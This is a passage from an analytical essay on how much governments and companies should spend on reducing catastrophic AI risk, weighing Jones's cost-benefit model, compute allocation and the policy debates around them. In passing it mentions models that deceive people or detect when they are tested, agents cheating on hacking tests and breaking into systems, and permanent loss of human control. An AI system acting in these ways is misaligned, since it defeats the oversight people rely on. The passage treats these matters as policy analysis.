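Jones finds that the best budget in the baseline case is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

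| Change from the baseline | Best budget, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Mitigable share of 20% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the mitigable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

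More effective spending can mean a smaller budget, as the 12.5% shows, because the job needs less money.

Jones's rough test for whether any spending is worthwhile multiplies three numbers: the effectiveness of spending (ξ), the length of the period in years, and what people would pay to remove all of the mitigable risk, measured in years of consumption. Some spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1. After a ten-year period, a 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40, so remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting. If the risk of losing that life is 1% and half of the risk is mitigable, removing the mitigable half is worth 0.6 years of consumption. The test then gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk, the mitigable share or the effectiveness of spending were five times smaller, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

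Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the assumptions at random from the ranges in the first table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and between the two in the remaining 1.8%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with a zero budget fell to 12.8%.

These figures come from Jones's March 2025 draft. His conference slides from that August repeat them, and Gilson gives the same average and share of zeros in January 2026. The published abstract keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% is usually justified.

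### A mismatch of units

The percentages don't fit Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

The likely cause is that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but measures spending as a share of a ten-year period. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 ten-year periods of consumption. With 18 in place of 180, the quick formula gives 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion for the United States, instead of 1.8%.

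The correction matters more in the fuller model, because it reduces the baseline recommended spending to zero. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75% would save an expected 850,000 American lives, but spending a full year's GDP to do so would cost about $34 million per life.

For a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. So the best budget is 15.8% of GDP for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. The table below recalculates the best budget with matching units, still assuming that half the risk can be mitigated.

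| Risk with no spending | A year's GDP removes 50% of the mitigable risk | It removes 90% | It removes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 0 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 6.9% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The same limit holds for Jones's risk function if the loss is the mitigable part of the risk. For a 1% risk, that part is worth 0.6 years of GDP, so the budget should not exceed 37% of that, which is 0.22 years of GDP, or 2.2% of GDP a year for a decade, however effective the spending is assumed to be.

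Jones's conclusion therefore holds for someone who puts the risk at 5% or more, but at 1% it holds only if safety spending works much better than he assumed.

### What people would pay to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which first circulated in 2025, reach even larger numbers, but for different questions. One is how much consumption people would give up, every year forever, to remove the risk completely. That amount isn't a budget, because people may be willing to give up more than removing the risk would cost, just as a homeowner might be willing to pay £5,000 to stop a leak that a plumber can fix for £200.

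They consider a 10% chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it takes over the main decisions in the economy, and assume that the economy otherwise grows by 30% a year. They find that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption each year to be certain of survival. This is less extreme than it sounds, because with such growth the remaining eighth would exceed today's consumption within about seven years. Even to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, people would give up at least 10% of their consumption.

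How much risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner find that if each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, a 45% risk of extinction is acceptable for growth of 30% a year. If the value of consumption levels off, which they think is more realistic, the acceptable risk drops to 0.28%.

The 0.28% figure depends heavily on the assumed subsistence level, below which people die. Setting today's consumption at about 47,000 times subsistence reproduces the paper's results, but that would mean a person could survive on roughly $1 a year. If subsistence is $1,000 a year, the acceptable risk rises to about 9%. The willingness to pay to remove a 10% risk is much less sensitive to this change, falling only from 87.5% to 75%. That finding supports spending more, but it doesn't show how much more,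 because it leaves out what the spending would achieve.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones and others assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. This matters less for Jones than it might seem, because his calculation starts from the probability of extinction, and anyone who thinks a misaligned system might leave people alone can use a lower probability.

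### Comparison with actual budgets

Even the corrected quick estimate of $56 billion a year is 5,600 times CAISSI's budget of $10 million. But the calculation covers everything that lowers the risk, whoever pays for it, including companies' safety teams, university research, defences against engineered viruses, and any income a country gives up by developing AI more slowly. An institute that tests models is a small part of that total.

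In his slides, Jones suggests slowing down AI development or concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research. This might greatly reduce the risk at little cost to the Treasury, though the loss to society would not be small. In earlier work, Jones found that even quite cautious people would accept a 25% risk of extinction from AI if it would also halve death rates. If AI could cure cancer, a delay would mean more deaths as well as lower incomes.

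Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts that anyone can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI. He puts American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP and spending on climate change at 0.6–1.2%. A country that followed Jones's advice would therefore have spent about as much on reducing the dangers of AI as it invested in the technology.

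A simpler and better test for an institute is how many lives it must save to justify its budget. At $10 million a life, CAISI's annual budget is justified if it saves one expected American life a year. It could do this by lowering the risk of extinction by one in 340 million, or by helping to prevent a single deadly attack on a hospital's computers. If Britain values a life at £2 million, AISI would need to save 50 expected lives a year to justify £100 million. Nobody can measure effects this small, but the requirement is modest for bodies that have already found ways around the safeguards against biological misuse. The test gives good grounds for funding the institutes at roughly their present size, but little guidance on whether to make them a hundred times larger.

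### How uncertain the risk is

No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so the risk estimates come from surveys and personal judgement. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), including 0.38% from a group of skilled forecasters.

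These numbers don't all cover the same period, which makes a large difference to a budget. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century. Ord multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe. Spread evenly, 10% a century is about 1% a decade. In the corrected table, going from a 10% risk to a 1% risk reduces spending from 15.8% of GDP to nothing. An even spread is probably wrong, though, because the risk depends on when very capable systems arrive.

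The surveys also have problems. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that small changes in the wording of an earlier survey changed the answers implausibly. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect survey answers, including overconfidence and the tendency to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that many of the questions are written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction.

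Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates needn't be accurate, because spending is often justified as long as the risk exceeds some low value. This is true of cheap measures, which pass a cost-benefit test at almost any level of risk, but not of a budget of several per cent of GDP.

A government should take a risk into account even when it is unsure how large the risk is. If it gives equal odds to a risk of 0.1% and one of 9.9%, it should act roughly as if the risk were 5%, at least when deciding whether to begin spending. Jones's simulations instead find the best budget for each of 10 million societies that know their own risk, and then average those budgets. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing which society it is in. With matching units and his original ranges, the first dollar of spending would return about 50 cents on average. If the risk can be as high as 10%,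 it would return about $2.60.

Lashkari also raises ambiguity aversion, which means planning for the worst plausible probability when nobody knows the true one. For a risk somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, a government would plan for 10%. But if the government is also unsure how well the spending would work, the same approach would lead it to assume that the money achieves nothing, so ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour spending.

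### How little anyone knows about effectiveness

Jones's two calculations illustrate how uncertain the effect of spending is. Suppose the United States spends $100 million a year on reducing the risk. Under the quick formula, spending another $1 million a year for ten years would lower a 1% risk by one in a million, saving 340 expected American lives at about $29,000 each. In the fuller model's baseline, the first lives saved cost about $25 million each. The paper's two assumptions therefore differ more than 800-fold at a realistic budget, and no experiment shows which is closer to the truth.

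Chevalier compares this with defending the Earth against asteroids, where the technology is much better defined. In 2022, NASA changed a harmless asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Alignment researchers have no equivalent test for systems more capable than today's.

She also estimates what America pays for this protection. She assumes that about $3 billion of spending halved the risk, cutting the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 expected lives at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value Jones puts on a life. The government has not gone on to spend nearly as much as his reasoning would justify, even though the method works and the public supports it.

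This may be because voters care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, in which case Jones sets the value of life too high. Or they may care as much but find tiny probabilities hard to think about, in which case governments are making a mistake that his calculation could help correct. The second explanation seems more likely because asteroid defence is popular, but Chevalier's figures are not enough to confirm it.

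### Whether the money could be used

Even if the optimal total is large, a government may not be able to spend the next billion dollars well. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. There are more now, but if each researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, $56 billion would pay for 56,000 researchers.

The Alignment Project gives a more direct measure. Funding all of the roughly 800 applications it received at the average grant, including those the assessors rejected, would have cost about £360 million. That is more than AISI could have afforded, but far less than 1% of British GDP, which is roughly £30 billion.

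If the budget grows faster than the number of able researchers, much of the extra money will go on higher salaries. A fund that doubles its spending to hire the same 100 people at twice the pay buys no additional safety. Higher pay eventually attracts people from other fields, but they need training first.

Computing is easier to buy than expertise, and alignment experiments on large models can use a lot of computing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) builds on this branch of economics and treats computing for safety as a resource to allocate in its own right. But more computing helps only if researchers have experiments worth running.

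Governments could usefully spend far more on protection against misuse, because much of the technology already exists. Shulman and Thornley list better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, and safer laboratories. Factories can make ten times as many masks much sooner than universities can train ten times as many alignment researchers. These measures would do little against an AI system that acts on its own, but they would also help against natural pandemics, so they would be worth something even if AI turned out to be harmless.

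### Spending to find out

The best argument for spending more despite this uncertainty is that some of the money would reduce it. Suppose a government is considering a $50 billion safety programme. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the programme would work and bring $150 billion in benefits, and an 80% chance that it would achieve nothing. The expected benefit is $30 billion, so the programme isn't worth the money.

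Now suppose a $1 billion pilot would show whether the programme works. There is a 20% chance that the government learns it should go ahead, with a net gain of $100 billion. The pilot is therefore worth $20 billion on average, or $19 billion after its cost. Even a less accurate pilot, which led the government to approve only half of the programmes that work and a tenth of those that don't, would be worth about $5 billion after costs.

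Jones's model can't capture this, because society chooses its budget only once. Lashkari suggests a version in which decisions about AI and information about its dangers develop together. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to pace AI development when nobody knows how productive safety work will be.

A study or pilot is worth funding only if its results arrive in time and officials act on them. A five-year study is too late for a risk that arrives in three years. The results can also mislead, because a training method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. A successful pilot could therefore lead a government to spend $50 billion on a method that stops working as models improve. This favours increasing budgets in stages, with the results of each stage deciding the size of the next, over setting them at a percentage of GDP from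 the start.

### Future generations and other countries

Jones counts only people alive today, and presents this as a strength of his argument. Adding one future generation the size of the present population, each with a full life ahead, triples the value at stake and raises his best budget from 15.8% to 29.5%. With matching units, the same addition raises the baseline budget from zero to about 2.7%. So the case for large spending depends on some concern for future people at a 1% risk and his baseline effectiveness, but not at a 5% risk.

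Giving weight to future generations can also imply extreme levels of spending. If 10 trillion people might live in the future and each counts as much as someone alive now, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 10,000 expected lives. At $10 million each, a government should pay $100 billion for it. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democracy can't adopt a principle that requires such sacrifices from voters, most of whom have only limited concern for people who may never exist. They recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce the risk by almost as much.

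Counting people in other countries may matter more in practice. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so if its research lowers the risk for everyone, more than 99% of the lives it saves are abroad. A British government that counts only British lives will reject many projects that would be excellent value for the world. Chevalier warns that countries may free-ride on each other's alignment research, and that if the United States restrains its own AI development, others may take more risks to catch up. An agreement to share the cost would help with free-riding, since each government would benefit from the others' spending as well as its own.

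## Safety, capability or something else: the arguments over public money

Jones's formula estimates how much a whole country should spend to reduce one risk. It does not determine whether taxpayers or companies should pay, or whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. Some people would rather spend it on AI itself, on defences against AI, or on addressing the harms AI already causes. Others think no amount of research can replace a halt in AI development.

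### Why companies supply too little safety

Suppose a company spends £50 million developing a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, and publishes the method. Rivals can copy it for almost nothing, and even people who have never bought an AI product are safer. Economists call such a method a public good because one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others, and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Since the company bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, it will spend too little from society's point of view.

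Esposito and Zhang set this out formally for tests that measure AI. Society does best if investment continues until the last pound brings one pound of benefit. A private producer that captures only a fraction of the benefit stops sooner, when its share of the benefit from the last pound equals one pound. As a made-up example, suppose that spending £*I* million brings benefits of £40 million × √*I*. Society would do best to spend £400 million. A company that captured half the benefit would spend £100 million, and one that captured a tenth would spend £4 million.

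*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a company must pay large costs for exploratory safety research before it knows whether the idea works. The paper therefore calls public grants essential, though it states only a strong suspicion that there is too little of this research and doesn't measure the shortage.

The argument is weaker for everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers reputational damage or pays a penalty. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The supplier may still invest too little, because the agencies don't pay it for the full benefit of a safer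 model.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the shortfall is probably larger. A company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If an accident would do £1 trillion of damage and the company is worth £100 billion, they bear at most a tenth of the loss.

Capability has no such problem attracting money, because customers pay for better models and investors expect to profit from them. An extra £100 million would add only about 0.03% to the roughly $400 billion that four technology companies invested in 2025, but it would pay for almost four more rounds of the Alignment Project.

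### The call for a third of research budgets

The best-known proposal for correcting the imbalance comes from Yoshua Bengio, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in *Science* in 2024, they called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Besides alignment, their list includes ways to test for dangerous tendencies and tools to defend against influence campaigns, biological threats and cyberattacks. They admitted that they didn't know whether technical work could solve the hardest problems in time.

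No major developer or government seems to have adopted the target. The closest commitment came earlier, in July 2023, when OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In May 2024 it disbanded the team responsible for that work. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that the accord doesn't commit them to any amount of computing power for safety.

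Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally, so the true safety share may be higher, but 6% would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third. Public funders are also well short of a third. A third of Britain's £2 billion AI action plan would be about £670 million, nearly three times what the plan gave AISI.

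If the target is a share of spending, safety spending rises automatically with capability spending. But such a target gives developers a reason to relabel existing work. A developer that already pays hundreds of people to make its product follow instructions could call their work safety research and meet much of the target without changing anything. Nobody has shown, also, that a third is the right share.

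### Capability and national power

The American government argues for capability on grounds of wealth and security. In its 2025 statement renaming the American centre, the US Department of Commerce promised "transformational advances" for the economy and national security, and gave the centre the job of ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. On this view, the leading country gets the new industries, the military advantage and the power to write the rules, and a country that holds back loses all of these to China.

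Some who hold this view also distrust the people who ask for caution. David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would suit it commercially, according to Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). Albergotti thinks the company's leaders believe what they say. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

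A better argument for capability should also appeal to people who worry about safety. Britain found out in September 2026 that a country without its own frontier developers can lose access to the models it wants to test. A careful developer may also lose its market to a reckless one. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues accept that this pressure is real, and warn that without better safety methods, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who take more risks. Cheaper safety methods would make that choice easier, so a government that wants to win the AI race also has a reason to pay for them.

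But wanting a country to lead in AI doesn't mean taxpayers should subsidise what investors already fund. Public money adds most where investors leave gaps, such as computing for universities. techUK points to another gap, the upfront cost of adopting AI, which firms of all sizes named among their main barriers in a March 2026 poll. It complains that none of the £128 million for AI and growth in Britain's October Budget appears to offset that cost. However, a firm that adopts AI keeps most of the benefit, so a loan might work as well as a grant.

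### Growing through a dangerous period

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* summarises an argument by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster technological development can lower the total risk if standing still isn't safe.

The risk from new technology can be divided into two kinds. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a dangerous level of technology, much as a house with bad wiring could catch fire on any night. Transition risk comes from each step to a new level, however long the step takes. If a dangerous period lasts 40 years and each year carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 18%. If technology develops twice as fast and the period lasts 20 years, the total falls to about 9.5%. Economic growth may also help because richer people value extra consumption less, and so are willing to spend more on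 safety.

Developing AI faster helps only if the world is safe once the dangerous period ends, and if safety work keeps pace. If the danger exists because nobody knows how to control advanced AI, moving faster also leaves less time to learn how. For example, a country that needs 30 years to solve that problem gains nothing by reaching the most dangerous systems in 20.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also treat technology as a single thing that moves faster or slower, but a government awarding grants can choose which technologies to advance. It could speed up vaccines and secure software without speeding up the training of larger models. That would bring many of the benefits of growth with less of the risk.

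### Resilience and institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what models can do. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part. They call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component today" and say it should become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think protections built into a few companies' products can't be enough.

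An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives another reason for this preference. Drastic measures to control a superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, whereas resilience is useful either way.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi and colleagues, divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance means keeping the attacker from using AI for it, defence means making the grid harder to break into, and remedy means being able to restart the grid after a total blackout. For an election disrupted by faked videos, the remedy might be to hold the vote again.

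AISI's test results support this approach to misuse. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so safeguards on a closed model may not delay a criminal for long. A hospital that has repaired its network, however, stays harder to attack. Resilience is less convincing against a system that could find new weaknesses faster than people could repair old ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the earlier essay, argues that progress on alignment is urgent because AI may be very different from previous technologies.

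Much of this dispute is about how soon very capable AI will arrive. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by frontier AI agents, which suggests that AI can't yet do open-ended research alone. But METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both findings can be true, because AI can speed up many parts of a project without being able to run all of it. If the acceleration continues, though, reforms that take a decade will come too late for the first very capable systems.

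Britain's latest Budget doesn't fit the claim that resilience is the most neglected part. By techUK's figures, it gave £295 million in total to biosecurity, the National Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, about two and a half times AISI's £120 million. The claim is more plausible for institutional reform, which Kapoor and colleagues also want. In their example, AI may find new medicines quickly, but patients will still wait years for them unless regulators find faster ways to test drugs.

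### Making developers pay

Many people who want more safety research don't think taxpayers should fund it when investors will keep the profits. Jones ends his paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should fund safety research. If buyers spent $200 billion a year on these chips, a 1% tax would raise $2 billion, about 25 times AISI's planned annual budget. The tax would also make capability research slightly more expensive, which some supporters would welcome.

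Frontier developers would pay less of this tax than its supporters might expect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. So most of the revenue would come from other users, including safety researchers and hospitals that analyse scans. A levy on spending to train frontier models would fall on the right companies, but they could disguise training as something else or, if only one country imposed the levy, train elsewhere.

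Another option is compulsory insurance against the harm a developer's models might do. An insurer that expected to pay the claims would have a reason to fund research into preventing that harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that the companies could own the insurer jointly. Requiring every company to join would then commit them all to a shared research programme, so none could benefit from the others' work without contributing. This could work for expensive but limited accidents, but not for human extinction, which would leave nobody to make a claim, or for other catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover.

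A government could also set a minimum standard and leave companies to pay for meeting it. In Tsoy's model this raises investment in safety, but a strict standard lowers profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

### Harms that people already suffer

Some critics think public debate gives imaginary dangers too much attention. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the fear of superintelligence to 1990s science fiction and call it "a scandal" that this still shapes the debate. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, finds AI companies surprisingly diligent at mapping risks, but worries about how they choose priorities and about the "orphan" risks that nobody takes responsibility for.

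The case for spending on present harms is strong because the victims are identifiable and a government can soon see whether its money helped. If biased software rejects qualified job applicants, researchers can measure the bias, change the software and measure again within a year, which nobody can do for extinction. The public-good argument applies here too, because the rejected applicant isn't the software company's customer, so competition doesn't protect her as it does Tsoy's travellers. AISI doesn't work on bias, which Peter Kyle left to other parts of government.

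Regulators often already have the legal power to act on a present harm, and need inspectors and lawyers rather than more research. The line between present and future harm has also moved, because investigators have been able to study real cases of loss of control since AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Critics who refuse to discuss more capable AI can't influence how governments prepare for it, as Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues.

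### Research or a halt

The most radical view is that safety research can't succeed in time, so governments should stop the development of more capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that capability was "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment, according to *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that "we could stop the labs." He thinks AI able to improve itself could be less than a year away and would probably kill everyone if it came that quickly.

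Some people who don't hold this position also provide evidence for it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, favours heavy investment in research on AI's risks but thinks a mature understanding could easily take decades. He proposes that companies adopt rough safety rules early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. Growiec and Prettner find that if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero, a planner acting for humanity might prefer not to develop transformative AI.

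Supporters of a halt also worry that safety work makes dangerous projects respectable. Albergotti quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who calls this "tractability washing". A government that announces a £27 million research fund might likewise lead voters to think it has the problem under control.

A halt in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, and an international halt would need a way to check that everyone complied. Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development so that alignment research can keep up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The chief executives of OpenAI and Nvidia prefer to let companies set a safe pace themselves, but this is hard to rely on because each company gains by going faster than the others.

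Alignment research and a halt to AI development don't compete much for public money. A halt would cost the Treasury little directly, though society might give up a great deal of income and medical progress. A halt would also achieve little without research, because developers would face the same danger when they resumed. People who want a halt therefore have good reason to support grants for alignment research and for ways to verify what a data centre is doing.

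### Whether public grants displace company spending

If the government pays for safety research, companies may spend less of their own money on it. Suppose, for illustration, that firms cut their safety budgets by 40p for each public pound. A £100 million programme would then add only £60 million of research, and each additional pound of research would cost taxpayers £1.67.

| Firms' response to each public pound | Extra research from £100m | Public cost of each extra £1 |
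|---|---|---|
| Add 20p | £120m | £0.83 |
| No change | £100m | £1.00 |
| Cut 40p | £60m | £1.67 |
| Cut 80p | £20m | £5.00 |

If each pound of safety research is worth £1.50 to society, the £60 million brings £90 million of benefits, a net gain of £30 million. Taxpayers have in effect given the other £40 million to the companies, which still have the money they didn't spend, so it isn't a loss to society as a whole. The programme does worse if the companies use that money to build more dangerous models.

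No study seems to have measured this effect for AI safety. The nearest figure is a forecast by the research firm Public First, which the trade body techUK cites in its request for a tax credit for open-source AI. Public First estimates that the credit would raise British companies' investment in such research by 25.5%, from £694 million to £871 million a year. But this is a different subsidy for a different kind of research. techUK doesn't say what the credit would cost, so readers can't tell how much of the extra £177 million would come from the Treasury.

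OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project does not prove that public funding attracts new private money, because OpenAI could have taken the sum from another part of its safety budget.

The size of the effect probably depends on the research. Companies already pay to make their models follow instructions because customers want that, so a grant for the same work could replace a lot of private spending. They have much less reason to fund a proof that a popular method can't work, or a test that might embarrass them. AISI chose neglected subjects for the Alignment Project, so 40p may be too pessimistic for that fund.

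### Whether safety research speeds up capability

Some safety research makes AI more capable. Tsoy lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the methods for reducing toxic or harmful output. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. It also made chatbots much more useful, and so easier to sell.

A report on risk can also help a competitor. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company redacted METR's report partly because the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat.

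Capability research can help safety in return. Anthropic (2026) holds that effective safety research needs close contact with frontier systems, though it has a commercial interest in this view because it sells them. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* sets out the opposite hypothesis, that researchers can do most of the important work with theory or with old models such as GPT-2. In that case, new capabilities mainly add dangers, such as models that deceive people or detect when they are being tested. Each side is probably right about some research. Researchers can prove a theorem about incentives without a new model, but they couldn't have studied how agents cheat on long hacking tests before agents could attempt them.

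Researchers have counted safety work but have not measured these spillovers. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* compares three companies' publications and finds a downward trend for Anthropic. Its biggest acknowledged fault is that it counts every publication equally. Anthropic's 6% figure is better because it measures computing power, but it covers only a single week and doesn't show how much the safety work advanced capability.

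The Alignment Project is too small to speed up AI through its spending alone. If its whole £27 million had gone into capability, it would have added less than 0.01% to what the four largest investors spent in 2025. But a single good idea could have an effect far out of proportion to its cost. If a proposal would also speed up training, as Stanford's work on optimisers might, assessors should ask for a larger safety benefit.

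### Taking computing power from customers or from research

A government could also change how companies use the computing power they already have. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, examines where extra computing for safety should come from. The model has one AI company, which starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating programmers' work to outperforming top experts at everything. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control.

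A regulator wants to make that catastrophe as unlikely as possible. It also limits how much service customers lose and allows no advance to arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might catch up. At any moment, the risk of catastrophe per month is:

(state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish two kinds of risk, state risk and step risk. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves all later risk. If *H* is the sum of monthly risk over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

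If the computing comes out of customers' share, capability advances on schedule and customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes out of capability research, progress slows, so safety researchers have more time before each new capability arrives. But people also live longer with each dangerous level of capability, and customers wait longer for better models.

In the main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75% if the company changes nothing. Raising safety's share of computing from 5% to 14.8%, by taking it from customers, makes safety knowledge grow about 36% faster and lowers the risk to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. Under this plan, more than a third of all computing goes to safety at first, and the share falls back to 5% about halfway to the final level of capability. Customers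 lose the equivalent of about two months of average service.

If the starting risk is 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%. In both cases *H* falls by about 49%.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not estimates of the real risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%, which is his reading of another judgement by the same group. Safety research therefore works well in the model largely because he assumed it does. The table shows the results under other assumptions when safety gets a constant 14.5% of computing.

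| Assumption | Risk with no change | Risk with 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Safety knowledge loses value as models advance | 87% | 77% |
| The danger continues after the 18 months | Over 99.9% | 99% |
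| Safety research also speeds up capability | 75% | 59% |

If safety research is a quarter as productive, tripling it barely helps. The spillover from safety research to capability matters much less. In the last row, computing used for safety advances capability a fifth as much as the same amount used for capability research, yet the risk is less than one percentage point higher than in the main scenario. Customers also get better models sooner, so the regulator could put still more computing into safety.

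Whether the argument for speed is right also depends on how productive safety research is. In the main scenario, slowing capability research lowers the risk, because the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, slowing down would raise the risk.

Whether the computing for extra safety work should come from customers or capability research depends partly on what happens after the 18 months. If the company can then give customers the computing that capability research no longer needs, delay hurts customers a lot, so the computing for extra safety work should come from their share at the start. If it can't, capability research should give up some of its share too. Capability research should also give up some if it starts with more than about 64% of the computing. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on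 computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. This suggests cutting capability research, although the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use.

The model can also estimate the effect of meeting the call to spend a third of research budgets on safety. With capability research at 50% of all computing, safety would need 25% to make up a third of the research total. Customers' share would fall from 45% to 25%, and they would lose about a quarter of their service over the 18 months.

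Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, moving ten percentage points of the spending to safety would redirect about $2.2 billion a year, roughly 28 times AISI's planned annual budget and more than grants could cover. A rule requiring the shift would need inspectors who can tell safety research from capability research, and even Anthropic's own figure for its safety share relies on staff labelling their work as best they could for one week.
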